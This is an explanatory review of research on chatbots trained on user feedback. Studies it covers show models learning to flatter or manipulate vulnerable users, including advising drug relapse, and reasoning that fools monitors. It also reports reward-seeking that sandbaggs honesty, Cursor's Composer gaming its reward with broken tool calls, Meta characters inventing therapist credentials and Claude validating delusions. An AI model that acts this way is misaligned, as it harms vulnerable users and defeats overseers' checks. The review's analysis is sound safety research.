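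This is a serious problem for any company that plans to clean its thumbs data before training on it, because removing every harmful example is not enough if users consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable replies. The same judge would have been more useful for checking replies before users saw them. It could have blocked most of the harmful replies in the therapy and political settings, though it would still have missed the subtler steering in the other two settings.

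After the talk, someone asked whether a company could identify gameable users and leave out their ratings. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since the trait that made a user vulnerable sometimes appeared in the model's reasoning. It could help in the therapy setting but not with bookings, where every user is gameable.

Carroll compares the effort to whack-a-mole. Each fix removes one form of manipulation, but the ratings still reward manipulation, so another form appears that the latest detector misses.

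### Why the benchmarks missed it

A company might hope to catch such a model with standard tests before release. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two sycophancy tests and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures whether the model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user hints at an answer. The second measures whether its comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution are kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

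The test scores often barely changed, even for models trained only with gameable users. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. This was because the model had learned to behave badly with people who showed a certain trait, and the tests included no such people.

Adding safety data made the test scores more misleading. Models trained with it looked less sycophantic and toxic on the tests but remained about as harmful to gameable users in the therapy setting. A company that looked only at the scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

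OpenAI's decision to test for sycophancy before release therefore addresses only part of the problem. Such tests should catch a model that flatters everybody, like the one in April 2025, but to catch one that flatters only a few users, the company would have to include realistic user histories. When a reader of their post suggested this, Williams and colleagues replied that it would probably be cheap enough to do regularly and would find some of the harmful behaviour, but not all. Outside researchers would struggle to do the same because they do not have the conversations the company used to train its model.

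### How the models' reasoning changed

Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies can read it to look for bad intentions. Williams and colleagues did not train their models to reason this way, but after training they asked a therapy model to reason in a private scratchpad before replying.

The researchers gave the model two versions of the same simulated user, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared losing his job because he could not stay awake. Only his character traits differed. When he was willing to look at what his addiction had done to his family, the model reasoned that he needed other ways to cope. When he depended on the chatbot's guidance, the model reasoned that the drug was the only way to protect his income and that validating him would keep him coming back, and it advised him to take some methamphetamine.

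The models' reasoning was rarely openly exploitative. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when this meant ignoring the facts. In one test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine, and the model's reasoning concluded that the doctors were wrong. Yet its answer was no when the researchers asked in general terms whether recommending drug use was ever excusable.

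The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. It is hard to know how much to conclude from this, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers also used an extreme prompt, repeatedly telling the model to ask itself why it wanted what it wanted, because it gave only vague reasons in response to milder prompts.

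*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025), a follow-up, supports the basic finding under cleaner conditions. Howe and Carroll trained a small Llama model to reason before answering and rewarded it for a particular tendency, such as choosing risky options or complying with harmful requests. When told to do the opposite, the model followed the instructions less as training went on in all five settings, and its reasoning gave increasingly strained explanations of why its answers were consistent with them.

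This reasoning could also mislead a monitor. Howe and Carroll asked another small model to check whether each answer followed the instructions. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A stronger monitor made this mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases. But companies usually monitor with small, cheap models, which may be safer if they judge the answer before reading the reasoning.

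### Simulated users and real evaluators

The obvious objection to the original experiment is that language models, not real people, played the users. The researchers had instructed some of these models to reward bad advice.

There is good evidence that language models are poor stand-ins for human users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people role-playing customers of an airline or a shop with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative, and when the assistant made a mistake they quietly tried something else instead of complaining. They also gave higher ratings than people did. On a 0 to 100 scale of resemblance to real users, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which had played the users in the risky-advice setting, scored 72.1. *Quantifying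 the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) likewise describes simulated users as more predictable and better organised than human ones.

Simulators that were equally generous to everyone would have produced the same labels as stricter ones, because the training loop used only the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Their lack of complaints is a bigger concern. A real customer might ask for a confirmation number, and a chatbot that lied about bookings would then do worse than it did in the simulation. Real ratings are also rarer and less consistent, which would probably slow the learning.

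Williams and colleagues reply that their argument does not depend on the users being typical. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to measure how often it does. If a small minority of real people reward harmful replies, the 2 per cent result suggests that a model could learn to identify those people. Testing this on real people would have meant repeatedly releasing a model that might encourage addiction or violence, which would be hard to justify.

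The reply is convincing, but it leaves open whether real people reward harmful chatbot responses and, if so, how many do. Some evidence from real people existed at the time, though it concerned mistakes rather than dangerous advice. Anthropic has since looked at this question in ratings of Claude.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on human judgements. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 computing and engineering students to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The readers had three minutes per answer, the students had ten, and both groups earned more for judging correctly.

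The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model built either from careful judgements of similar answers or from ordinary users' votes on ChatBot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded passing two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers approved (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
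|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatBot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, but the answers were correct hardly more often. The models had become better at making their answers look correct. The question-answering model invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the tests evaluators tended to write.

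Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Most evaluators got worse, so the result did not come from a few gullible ones. Reduced effort was not the cause, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward signal was the cause. The researchers also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing, though it had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

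These results make the simulated ones more believable, because real people were fooled and one of the reward models was trained on real users' votes. Williams and colleagues call these results a conservative estimate, because a model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge it but may have a great deal about a user. That argument is good for the targeting of individual users but weaker for mistakes that go unnoticed. Wen's evaluators had a few minutes and no way to find out what happened next, while a user whose program crashes will soon discover the mistake. Wen's study also did not involve anything like a person asking for permission to relapse.

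In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content such as false product claims or disinformation increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In a smaller check on the sales task, real people compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases. So training on simulated approval can also win real approval. But the share of sales pitches in which that model misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, too little to explain the preference. Most of the improvement probably came from better writing, with some extra dishonesty as a side effect.

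Some evidence also comes from real products. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This may be a coincidence, since these companion apps also attract lonely and distressed people. Meta later trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions from its users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that the most heavily optimised version began repeatedly saying goodbye with love, a mostly harmless example of a chatbot gaming feedback from real users.

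### Learning what the grader wants

The models in the original experiment may have learned only a habit, such as agreeing with people who seem dependent. A more capable model could learn the more general strategy of working out what earns a high score and then doing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

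Højmark and colleagues test whether a model is reward-seeking by changing what it believes. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. If each copy then follows the grader's preference, the model is reward-seeking. They first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, and it identified the right authority.

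They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the model had become much more sensitive during training to what it believed the grader rewarded. Later versions also followed the grader's preferences over those of users or the company more often on harmless questions of coding style.

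The scores in this run came from automated graders, not users, so the study does not show that thumbs ratings have the same effect. But it suggests how correcting a manipulative chatbot could go wrong. If a company penalises flattery, a reward-seeking model may learn only that this grader penalises flattery, and flatter again wherever it expects a different one. It could also do well on a sycophancy test by recognising the test.

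Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, where models get especially intensive training. They add that a chatbot trained on people's judgements may be most sensitive to what earns a reward in conversation.

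## Meta's chatbots trained on reactions and engagement

Meta has published detailed accounts of two chatbot systems that it trained on the reactions of real users. One is Meta AI, its general assistant. The other is the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp.

### Why Meta chose the heart

Developers usually train a chatbot on the judgements of paid annotators, who compare replies by following written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper by Meta researchers, objects that this teaches a model what researchers think people should prefer, while users have goals and values that annotators may not share. The objection is fair, because an annotator who compares two replies to a stranger's message about a break-up can't know which one the stranger needed. But the annotator isn't swayed by flattery aimed at the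 stranger, and Meta gave up that protection when it trained on users' own reactions.

The researchers considered several signals, including thumbs ratings, whether the user kept chatting, and whether they came back the next day. They chose the love reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding a message. Only about 0.1 per cent of the assistant's messages receive one, but at Meta's scale that is enough to train on, and a heart is hard to mistake for a complaint.

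They also wanted a signal that correlated with long-term satisfaction, which they measured by whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the rate of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 per cent higher. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7 per cent lower odds. However, staying is itself a form of engagement, so this measure doesn't show whether the product benefits users.

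The team then trained a reward model on a million conversations to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, the model scored the first higher about 85 per cent of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in A/B tests. The researchers therefore suggest using it to block releases that would earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

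Its weaknesses were predictable, given that the data came from users. It was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

### What the model learned from hearts

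The researchers trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest score.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in love reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
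| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The 28 per cent rise took hearts from about 1,000 per million replies to about 1,280. But everyone who used the new version encountered its changed way of speaking, including the great majority who never send a heart.

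Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, since the score has no natural zero. The formula used to train the helpfulness model is more informative, because it converts a difference between two scores into the chance that an annotator would prefer one reply to the other. By that formula, the aggressive version's loss of 0.25 means that annotators would choose the baseline's reply about 56 per cent of the time. That decline is modest but real, and safety violations on hostile prompts also rose. Yet according to the paper's introduction, the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

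Part of the downside may come from how the researchers combined the three rewards. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so a reply in the love set was scored only on the predicted heart, whether or not it was useful. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but they did not test this.

The most visible change in the trained versions was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, though their replies were about as long as before. When a user said thank you, the baseline wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a higher-scoring reply wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users in these conversations may have given a heart because a kind word helped, or because the chatbot told them what they wanted to hear about a partner,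 and Meta measured nothing that would distinguish the two.

People often send a heart as they leave a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart, so the model learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. A user who typed gibberish got repeated goodbyes, and a user who said hello was told that it had been nice chatting. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

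Meta lists only the aggressive version as visibly gaming the reward, although the moderate version's goodbyes had almost tripled. The extra goodbyes were at least easy to spot, and they worked against the company's interest in longer chats, whereas some companion apps try to stop users from leaving. Subtler gaming would be harder to find. The researchers concede that reading samples and running a sentiment classifier will not reveal finer changes in behaviour, and that the problem is worse when users, rather than researchers, define what the model is learning to do.

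### Fifteen versions of a more engaging character

Meta made engagement the explicit goal for its social characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of the underlying model between March 2024 and March 2025. Meta tested the first seven mainly in-house and released the other eight after the public launch in July 2024.

Each version went through the same cycle. Meta sampled conversations with the current model, and paid annotators compared alternative replies. They were again the main source of reward, but now their task was to choose the reply that would engage a user more. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the next version was trained on its scores. Finally, Meta compared the new version with the old one in a week-long A/B test, usually on a tenth of traffic each.

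The tests used two engagement metrics. Breadth is the share of days in the week on which a user engaged with a character, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as the number of messages sent, among people who engaged at least once. Depth needs to be read alongside breadth because it leaves out users who stop engaging. For example, if three users send 2, 10 and 30 messages, depth is 14. If a new version drives the first user away, breadth falls, but depth rises to 20 even though nobody has sent more messages.

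The table shows the results for the eight public versions and the reward model's win rates, which are relevant to what went wrong in version 12.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
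| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. Their figures show seven gains on each measure, but only six versions gained on both. In four of those six, both gains were statistically significant. The overall trend is still clearly upwards.

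Some of the rise in engagement had nothing to do with how the characters talked. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and in a separate test this feature raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, which is about as much as version 9 raised it overall. People also come back to a product because it has become more fun. Higher engagement is therefore compatible with manipulation but poor evidence of it.

### Version 12 and the ceiling on win rates

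Before each release, Meta gave the old and new models the same prompts and counted how often the reward model preferred the new model's reply. A win rate of 50 per cent means no change. Version 12 won 70.7 per cent of the time on prompts from users but only 43.7 per cent on prompts from staff and contractors. When users talked to it, engagement breadth stayed flat and engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent.

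Nie and colleagues conclude that the training had exploited errors in the reward model. Suppose, for example, that a reward model wildly overrates one reply in a hundred. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of four replies will have an overrated one among them about 4 per cent of the time, but with 200 replies this rises to 87 per cent. Searching harder for a high score therefore makes it more likely that the chosen reply is one the model scored wrongly.

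These mistakes also become more common as the chatbot changes. A reward model trained on data up to mid-November 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats from late December only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the December data raised accuracy to 67 per cent.

After version 12, Meta adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65 per cent, and ideally near 60. Nie and colleagues say that the later versions kept to the rule and that engagement recovered. But version 14 had a win rate of 68.1 per cent on user traffic and the biggest gain in breadth, and version 11, at 66.5 per cent, had the second biggest. A second reward model, which compares two replies directly, put version 14 just under the limit, at 64 per cent. Elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 70 per cent. One failure is too little evidence to set a limit, and the gap between the two win rates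 looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and under 6 for every other version.

Both of Meta's systems came to depend on limits set by their developers. The assistant had a limit on the weight given to hearts, and the characters had a limit on how far a new version could outscore the old one. These limits keep a model within the range where the reward model's predictions are reliable. They don't protect users when the reward model correctly predicts that people will respond to flattery. Version 12 counted as a failure because users didn't show the approval that the reward model had predicted. A version that won users over by telling them what they wanted to hear could have stayed within the limit and passed its A/B test.

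### Four biases in users' ratings

Meta also built models to predict whether users of its characters would respond to a reply by continuing the chat within ten minutes, sending a heart, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or writing a comment. In a small study, predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation agreed well with the annotators' reward model. Nie et al. still judged such signals unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, which is how their colleagues had used hearts, and they give four reasons.

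The first is delayed feedback. When a chatbot asks a clarifying question, users tend to give a thumbs-up only to the answer that follows. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore scores a long immediate answer higher than a clarifying question that would have led to a better answer.

Ratings also cluster at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, so they favour flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye from the same pattern.

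The third bias arises because people use chatbots for different activities, and the ratio of positive to negative ratings differs widely between activities such as romantic role-play and making pictures. If nine in ten ratings are positive for one activity and six in ten for another, a reward model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the activity, without learning anything about what makes a reply good.

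Finally, a rating may reflect the earlier conversation. A user who has enjoyed the last twenty minutes may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre reply, and the reward model then learns to predict the user's contentment instead of the reply's quality.

These biases mainly threaten quality. Only the second leads directly to flattery, and the list leaves out cases where a user sincerely approves of a reply that misled them.

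Meta still used two of the signals, predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation, in a smaller role. To build training examples, it had candidate models write several replies to real users' prompts, ranked the replies partly by these two signals, and kept the best one if it scored well enough. This leaves less room to exploit the scoring than reinforcement learning does, because each choice is among a handful of existing replies. But the training data still favored replies that keep people talking, and Meta still judged every version by engagement in A/B tests. The ranking did not use the models that predicted thumbs-down and written comments, the signals closest to a complaint.

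Removing a bias from the reward may not be enough either. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, so that it could not favour them, and trained the chatbot for 120 steps. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Nobody at Meta appears to have tested whether flattery spreads in the same way. If it does, a company would have to remove flattery from the conversations it trains on as well as stop rewarding it.

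### How a coding assistant avoided bad scores

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, lets users' behaviour shape its models much more quickly than Meta does. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward for the editor's suggestion feature. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and loses 0.25 if not, and showing nothing scores zero. The model therefore does better to stay silent when the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent. Cursor intended this silence, and the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

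The same arithmetic caused problems in Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of the model every five hours. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor began to count broken calls as failures, and it changed the reward after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

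Users' thumbs ratings encouraged Meta's models to ask too few clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward encouraged Composer to ask too many. Neither score reflected whether a question was needed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation. People who need working code will not put up with a model that cheats, so each attempt becomes in effect a bug report. This is plausible for programming, where users soon run the code. Cursor can also check whether an edit survives in the user's project, which is closer to a real outcome than a thumbs-up. In one A/B test, surviving edits rose by 2.3 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1 per cent. But the argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and a lonely person talking to an Instagram character cannot test its replies the way a programmer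 can test code by running it.

### What Meta's loop could correct

Nie and colleagues describe their process as self-correcting. They write that faults that appear in one version disappear within a few more versions, as long as the company monitors closely.

Meta's staff corrected several faults in the model by noticing each one, finding a way to count it and collecting data against it. The share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused on internal prompts jumped from 17 to 29 per cent in version 5, but was below 15 per cent by version 15. On a set of hard test cases, the model had answered 75 per cent of Hindi speakers in the wrong language, and new training data cut this to 1.5 per cent. Endless repetition fell by more than half. These improvements depended on staff, so calling the training loop "self-correcting" gives it too much credit.

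Other examples are less convincing. The paper says that after version 12 Meta reduced a surge in emojis, but its full results give no emoji figure for any later version. They show emojis in 16.7 per cent of version 12's replies, fewer than in version 10. Wrongful refusals on users' prompts rose again in version 15, from 14.9 to 20.4 per cent, and there is no later version to show whether they fell.

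The claim also depends on what the company monitors. Meta's eleven main measures of the characters' replies covered length, lists, emojis, positive sentiment, broken instructions, cooperation, stock phrases, walls of text, wrongful refusals and preachiness (two measures). None measured deception, flattery or emotional dependence. Some scores would have improved as a character became more sycophantic. For example, a reply that praises a reckless plan is positive and cooperative, and it is less likely to be marked as preachy than one that urges caution.

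Breadth and depth could not have filled the gap, because both are averages. If 2 per cent of active users went from sending an average number of messages to sending three times as many, and nobody else changed, depth would rise by 4 per cent. Meta would see the same rise whether those people had found a game they enjoyed or had stopped seeing their friends.

Meta had separate safety checks. Classifiers screened characters, prompts and replies, specialists tried to provoke bad behaviour before each release, and people reviewed characters that users had reported. These checks can stop openly harmful content, but a character that gradually makes someone dependent may never write anything that breaks a rule.

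Some signs of manipulation are easy to count. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) measured how often replies ended with "engagement bait", a closing line meant to draw another message. After reinforcement learning, the share rose by about 18 percentage points in ordinary models and 23 in models that reason before they answer. Meta had counted goodbyes and follow-up questions for its assistant. A similar count for its characters, broken down by how heavily people used them, would have taken little effort, although it would have missed deception.

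Journalists found deception on AI Studio, the Meta service for which the company had built these models. In April 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* described weeks of conversations with therapist characters there. When asked for credentials, most invented degrees, private practices and licence numbers. One told a reporter who claimed to be severely depressed that it was a licensed psychologist with more than ten years' experience.

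Closer adherence to characters' instructions, which Meta counted as progress, may have contributed to this. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent. If the instructions describe a therapist, admitting to being a computer program looks like breaking them. A user who believed the character's credentials would have had no reason to complain, and might well have kept talking.

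Four US senators asked Meta to "immediately investigate and limit the blatant deception", according to the Office of Senator Cory Booker. 404 Media reported that the senators' staff had reproduced many of the journalists' results. It also reported that Instagram had separately begun blocking minors from AI Studio.

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes a more serious case. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had suffered a stroke and had recently been getting confused, talked on Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a character Meta itself had created. He repeatedly asked whether she was real. The chatbot assured him that she was and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet her, and died three days later.

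Wongbandue's case shows how little users' reactions may reveal, although Horwitz does not identify the model behind Billie, so it is not evidence about any particular version of CharacterFlywheel. Wongbandue sent no complaint, and on a measure like depth each of his messages would have counted in the chatbot's favour. The warning sign was in the conversation, where he was confused and kept asking the same question, but his family discovered it only when they looked at his phone after his fall.

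Meta corrected the two kinds of fault at very different speeds. It took about six weeks to replace version 12, which had reduced depth by 2.9 per cent. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie was still telling a Reuters reporter that she was real and suggesting dates at an actual bar. Current and former employees told Horwitz that the company's rules for its chatbots reflected its emphasis on engagement. After Reuters asked about those rules, Meta removed the passages that allowed romantic role-play with children but kept the provisions that let its chatbots give false information to adults.

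## How Claude users rated conversations that could harm them

The best evidence of how real users generally judge conversations that might harm them comes from Anthropic's Claude. Wongbandue's case and the simulations by Williams and colleagues cannot show this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used one set of conversations to estimate how often Claude could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, and a separate set to find out whether users gave such conversations a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

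### How Anthropic studied conversations that nobody read

The first set contained 1,499,397 conversations, a random sample from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers analysed them with Clio, a tool that Anthropic built for studying conversations privately and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four main steps:

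1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details.
2. The software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers.
3. It discards any group that comes from too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short description for each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

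If a question has fixed answers, such as "none" or "severe", the tool counts them. Analysts see the counts and descriptions, and Anthropic says its employees cannot access the raw conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company can afford to examine the conversations of users who never press a feedback button. But the privacy protections can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got a local copy of the system to reveal private details from invented medical chats.

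Privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic (2026) warns that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that nobody can read the conversations to check.

### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued or what they did next, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the degree to which a conversation could have these effects. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness, so there is a potential for harm even if the doctor never misuses that power.

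The examples in the table follow Anthropic's own summary of the study, which imagines a person deciding whether to leave a job.

| Kind of distortion | Example | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude misleads her about which other jobs would suit her | About 1 in 245 conversations | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | She begins to put titles and pay above the creative work she really cares about | About 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
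| Action | She sends a cover letter by Claude that stresses qualifications she is unsure of and omits what motivates her | About 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common severe risk, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

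Action distortion potential was the most common of the three at the moderate level. It had the lowest severe rate, but this does not show that it is the rarest problem, because a severe action rating requires the user to hand over many decisions in different parts of life, which one conversation will seldom reveal. A single confirmed delusion can be enough for a severe reality rating.

A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on every measure. In a comparison on 50 conversations, its ratings matched human ratings exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time.

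The second figure offers limited reassurance because the researchers later group moderate and severe conversations together, so confusing mild with moderate moves a conversation into or out of that group. Fifty test conversations are also too few to rule out that the classifier wrongly rates one screened conversation in a hundred as severe, which would be enough to produce nearly all the cases of severe reality distortion potential. The reported rates could also be too low, since the screening step missed about 12 per cent of the moderate and severe conversations in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues present their rates as a broad picture, not as precise estimates.

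### What users asked for

In some of the worst conversations, Claude told people that technical glitches or chance meetings proved that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. In others, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Claude rarely invented the false belief. More often, the user raised a suspicion, Claude validated it, and the user built a larger theory on the reply. Most conversations with reality distortion potential worsened in this way as they went on.

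Conversations about values and actions were usually steadier. Some users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story. Others asked what to say to someone they were dating. Claude wrote the messages and sometimes told them how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

Anthropic stresses that these users were "not being passively manipulated". They asked for verdicts and scripts, and Claude supplied them. Disempowerment is therefore a wider category than manipulation. A man who asks Claude to write an apology to his sister and sends it unchanged has let Claude do something personal for him, but nobody has deceived him or exploited a weakness. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else's judgement can be sensible. Validating a frightened person's belief that he is being followed is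 closer to manipulation, because it encourages a weakness that he would not want encouraged if he saw it clearly. Reality distortion is therefore the most relevant of the three kinds of disempowerment to whether feedback can protect people from manipulation.

The descriptions of these conversations need to be read with some caution. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic tells researchers that the tool's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the tool's instructions favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour clearly. However, Sharma and colleagues described only conversations that a separate classifier had already flagged, a precaution Anthropic now recommends.

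Uncritical acceptance also seems to be unusual among Claude users generally. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, independently studied 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 with the same tool. Users led the work in 72 per cent of them and reworked Claude's output far more often than they used it unchanged. Unmodified use fell from 21 per cent on trivial tasks to 13 per cent on high-stakes ones. But personal health and lifestyle advice scored near the bottom of their scale of stakes, which gives weight to legal, financial and public consequences. Sharma and colleagues found some of the highest disempowerment potential in conversations of this kind.

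About one conversation in 300 contained signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential was more common when users were vulnerable, attached to Claude, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to recognise gameable users by such traits. If a classifier can find these traits in real conversations, a chatbot trained on users' ratings could probably learn to find them too.

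### Ratings above the average

The second dataset consisted of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Anthropic keeps rated conversations much longer than ordinary ones, so the researchers could study more than a year of them. But users who give ratings are a self-selected group, and they may mostly rate conversations that were unusually good or bad. The rate of disempowerment potential in this dataset is therefore weak evidence of how common it is among Claude users in general.

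Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8 per cent of conversations in the dataset. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds.

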